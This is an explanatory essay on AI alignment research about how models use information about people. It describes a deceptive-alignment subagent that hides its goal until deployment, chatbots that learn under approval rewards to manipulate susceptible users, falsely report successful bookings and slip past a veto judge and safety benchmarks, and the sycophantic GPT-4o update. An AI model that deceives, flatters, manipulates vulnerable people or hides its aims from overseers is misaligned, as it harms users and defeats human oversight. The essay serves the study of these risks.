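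The third reply concerns oversight, which Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in a conversation published in 2021. Shah agreed that modeling people brings a system closer to manipulating them. But he argued that a system's task mainly determines how much it learns about people, so a system that works on physics would learn little about them even if people supervised it.

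Garrabrant replied that this depends on what people supervise. If they check only whether the answers are right, their feedback can contain little information about them. If they also judge how the system reasons, it has to learn what they consider good reasoning. Shah had not appreciated this point before, and accepted it for systems that work on physics. He suggested, as a made-up figure, that judging the reasoning might give such a system ten times as much information about people. For a system that works in sales or marketing, he thought it would add about 1%, because the task already requires so much information about people.

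Avoiding such supervision also carries a risk, because the system may learn to reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant considered the two risks different enough that researchers should work on both.

His main reason for avoiding human models had also changed since 2019: he now stressed that avoiding them might make bad behaviour easier to detect. If a system should be thinking only about physics, any sign that it is thinking about people is a warning. Overseers lose that warning when thinking about people is part of the system's job. They then have to distinguish honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning, and Garrabrant had little hope that anyone could do this for a system much smarter than humans.

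This is a better argument than the one about closeness in design, because researchers can partly test it by looking inside models. The evidence so far is mixed. Probes can read much about users and characters from a model's activations, but the small models that Steele and colleagues studied used much of the same processing for paintings and films as for tracking beliefs. A detector meant to flag when a model is thinking about people might therefore raise many false alarms.

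Shah was more optimistic about human oversight, which he thought was at least a hundred times more likely to work than Garrabrant's approach. He doubted that a system could remain ignorant of people as it became far more capable, because if it wanted resources, it would have a reason to learn about whoever controlled them. Garrabrant did not expect his own approach to succeed either, but he was pessimistic about the alternatives. They agreed that it would be safer to use AI for science and engineering than for sales and marketing.

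Developers have since done the opposite, training the leading models on vast amounts of human writing. How training leads these models to use information about people matters more than whether they needed it.

### What a faithful imitator would do

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Since training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, anyone who expects it to end in extinction needs to explain carefully how the training would fail.

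One reader objected that nobody has ever had the opportunity to rule the world unopposed, so we have no data on what people would do with it. Some people would surely take it. This is a good objection, because an imitator with much more power than its demonstrators would face choices they never faced. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe, but for a different reason, which was that it was unlikely to give an AI that much power.

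Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which describe part of an imitator taking over the whole for its own ends. The hardest to dismiss is their adaptation of Evan Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument about deceptive alignment. Suppose training happens to produce a network that contains a "subagent", a part with its own goal. The subagent works out that it is in training and that poor predictions would lead to changes in its parameters. It therefore keeps the network's imitation of people accurate and waits until deployment to pursue its goal. During training, this network would score as well as an honest imitator, so the loss alone would not favor the honest one.

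Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent would not need the beliefs this plan requires. It exists only because it helps the network make a prediction, and each prediction is finished before anything happens in the outside world. A subagent that represented only the computation it was part of would be simpler and just as useful.

They also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Another part of the network has to do the actual imitating, and during training the subagent's only job is to approve what that part produces. As they put it, a rock could do that job, so training should gradually put the subagent's parameters to better use. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built and gets more complicated if the subagent and the imitating part share parameters. The argument would also be weaker if the subagent's planning helped to predict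 people who plan, since training would then tend to preserve it.

Another of the six objections, from Yudkowsky, concerns that kind of planning. He argues that a system able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must be able to work it out itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. An imitator might work out which emails someone would send to have computers manufactured, and use the result only to predict what that person will type next. No computers are manufactured unless someone sends the emails. The distinction is useful, but developers now routinely let language models send emails and run programs, and in those systems the predicted words do take effect.

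Even if Cohen and Hutter are right that imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction, a faithful imitator would still deceive people in ordinary ways. People lie to make sales, avoid blame and spare each other's feelings, so a system that never lied would be a poor imitation of them. Cicero was probably imitating such lies when it made an excuse about a girlfriend.

Cohen and Hutter consider systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term much more dangerous than imitators. Today's chatbots are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly penalize the model for diverging from the original imitator. If the imitator would behave in some way with probability p, making the model certain to behave that way incurs a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, multiplied by a weight that the developers choose. For a behaviour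 with a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is about 10 bits before weighting, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced system when the original model is a predictor that learns from data. One reason is that a good predictor should be uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including bad ones, and the penalty for those is then small. Even if a pure imitator is safe, it may not stay safe once developers train it to earn rewards.

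### Rewarding a chatbot for users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model's reward comes from the people it talks to. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chatbot. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which gave its replies something like a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers wrote no instruction to manipulate anyone, and training simply made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

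They used four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool has failed | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
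| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every case, apart from some of the advice conversations, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly.

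Few people in therapy would approve of a chatbot encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers then gave most of the therapy users a background that implied they were independent and made their own decisions. The rest, the susceptible users, had a background that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

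This is strong evidence that a reward for approval can produce targeted manipulation, at least in simulation, but weaker evidence that the chatbot had much of a model of the people it targeted. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the backgrounds, and the chatbot may have learned only which phrases in them predicted that a user would approve of encouragement. Garg's criticism of probes trained on role-played conversations applies here too. The effect persisted when the researchers did not tell the chatbot that the susceptible users were gullible, so it did not depend on that cue. But they did not examine the chatbot's activations to see what it represented about users.

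### Flattery and targeting

Flattery and targeted manipulation require different amounts of information about the user. Suppose susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 80%. The chatbot's average approval then depends on its strategy and on the share of users who are susceptible.

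| Strategy | 2% susceptible | 60% susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 79.0% | 50% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% | 58% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% | 86% |

A chatbot that can't tell users apart gains from encouraging everyone only if more than 54% of users are susceptible, but one that can tell them apart gains from targeting the susceptible users, however few there are. In this example, when 2% of users are susceptible, targeting them gains only 1.2 percentage points, but training can still favour doing so.

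When susceptible users are rare, the chatbot also needs good evidence before targeting is worthwhile. If 2% of users are susceptible, it benefits from encouraging someone only after seeing a cue at least 57 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A vague impression that someone sounds trusting would not be enough. In the therapy setting, the backgrounds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote may have supplied cues this strong, but a single message from a real person rarely would. A chatbot that remembered months of conversations might have enough evidence.

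Flattery requires much less knowledge of the person. A chatbot can praise someone's poem without knowing anything about them, and it can agree with their politics using only the opinion they have just expressed. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the feedback, they have also written the messages, which may reveal their weaknesses.

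In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. Training that raised sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media a 7.5% gain in engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation. Telling the models to remain truthful did not prevent this. A model doesn't need information about any one listener to make a false claim that appeals to a whole audience, so better privacy or shorter memories would do little to stop this kind of deception.

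### Safeguards that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. In one, they mixed ordinary safety training data into every round. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data.

In the other, GPT-4o-mini vetoed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that trained the chatbot to avoid the vetoed replies. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, they stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. It learned instead to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to travel to New York in such weather. Users would soon discover a false booking but might never notice that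 they were being discouraged.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. Filtering out bad examples one at a time may therefore not stop a chatbot from learning the pattern they share.

Standard tests were even less useful. Training often had no effect on the chatbot's scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety training improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

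The researchers also let one version of the model, trained with 10% susceptible users, reason privately before it replied. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and quite often supported deceiving users for their supposed benefit. It rarely stated plainly harmful motives, so an overseer who looked only for signs of malice would have missed most of these examples. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

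No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that running the same training on vulnerable people would be costly and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. That study supports the general mechanism, but it didn't measure how often real users would reward the extreme behaviour in the therapy setting, or whether a chatbot could recognise those who would.

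### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

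The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward had probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not publish tests of each change's contribution, so the case is only a plausible example of training on approval going wrong.

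OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as those in the simulations. The model generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it launched the model because of the positive results. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

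OpenAI describes a general shift towards pleasing people, and reports no evidence that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable users. The closest thing to targeting in its account is that, in some cases, what the model remembered about a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Even without targeting, flattery can do the most harm to vulnerable people, because encouragement to act on impulse is more dangerous for someone in a crisis than for someone choosing furniture.

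### Testing ability and tendency separately

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained rarely wrote encouraging replies about drugs before training, but it presumably could have, since it learned to do so within a few rounds. Tests of what it could do and what it tended to do would have given different results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures the two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures efficacy by how far a model changes people's beliefs and decisions, and propensity by how often the model uses manipulative tactics.

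Targeting makes propensity hard to measure, because the result depends on who takes part. If a model manipulates only the 2% of users who are susceptible, a test with 100 randomly chosen people has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰). Even if the test included two of them, testers might dismiss two bad conversations out of a hundred as noise. To find such behaviour, testers would have to seek out or simulate susceptible users and compare how the model treats them with how it treats everyone else.
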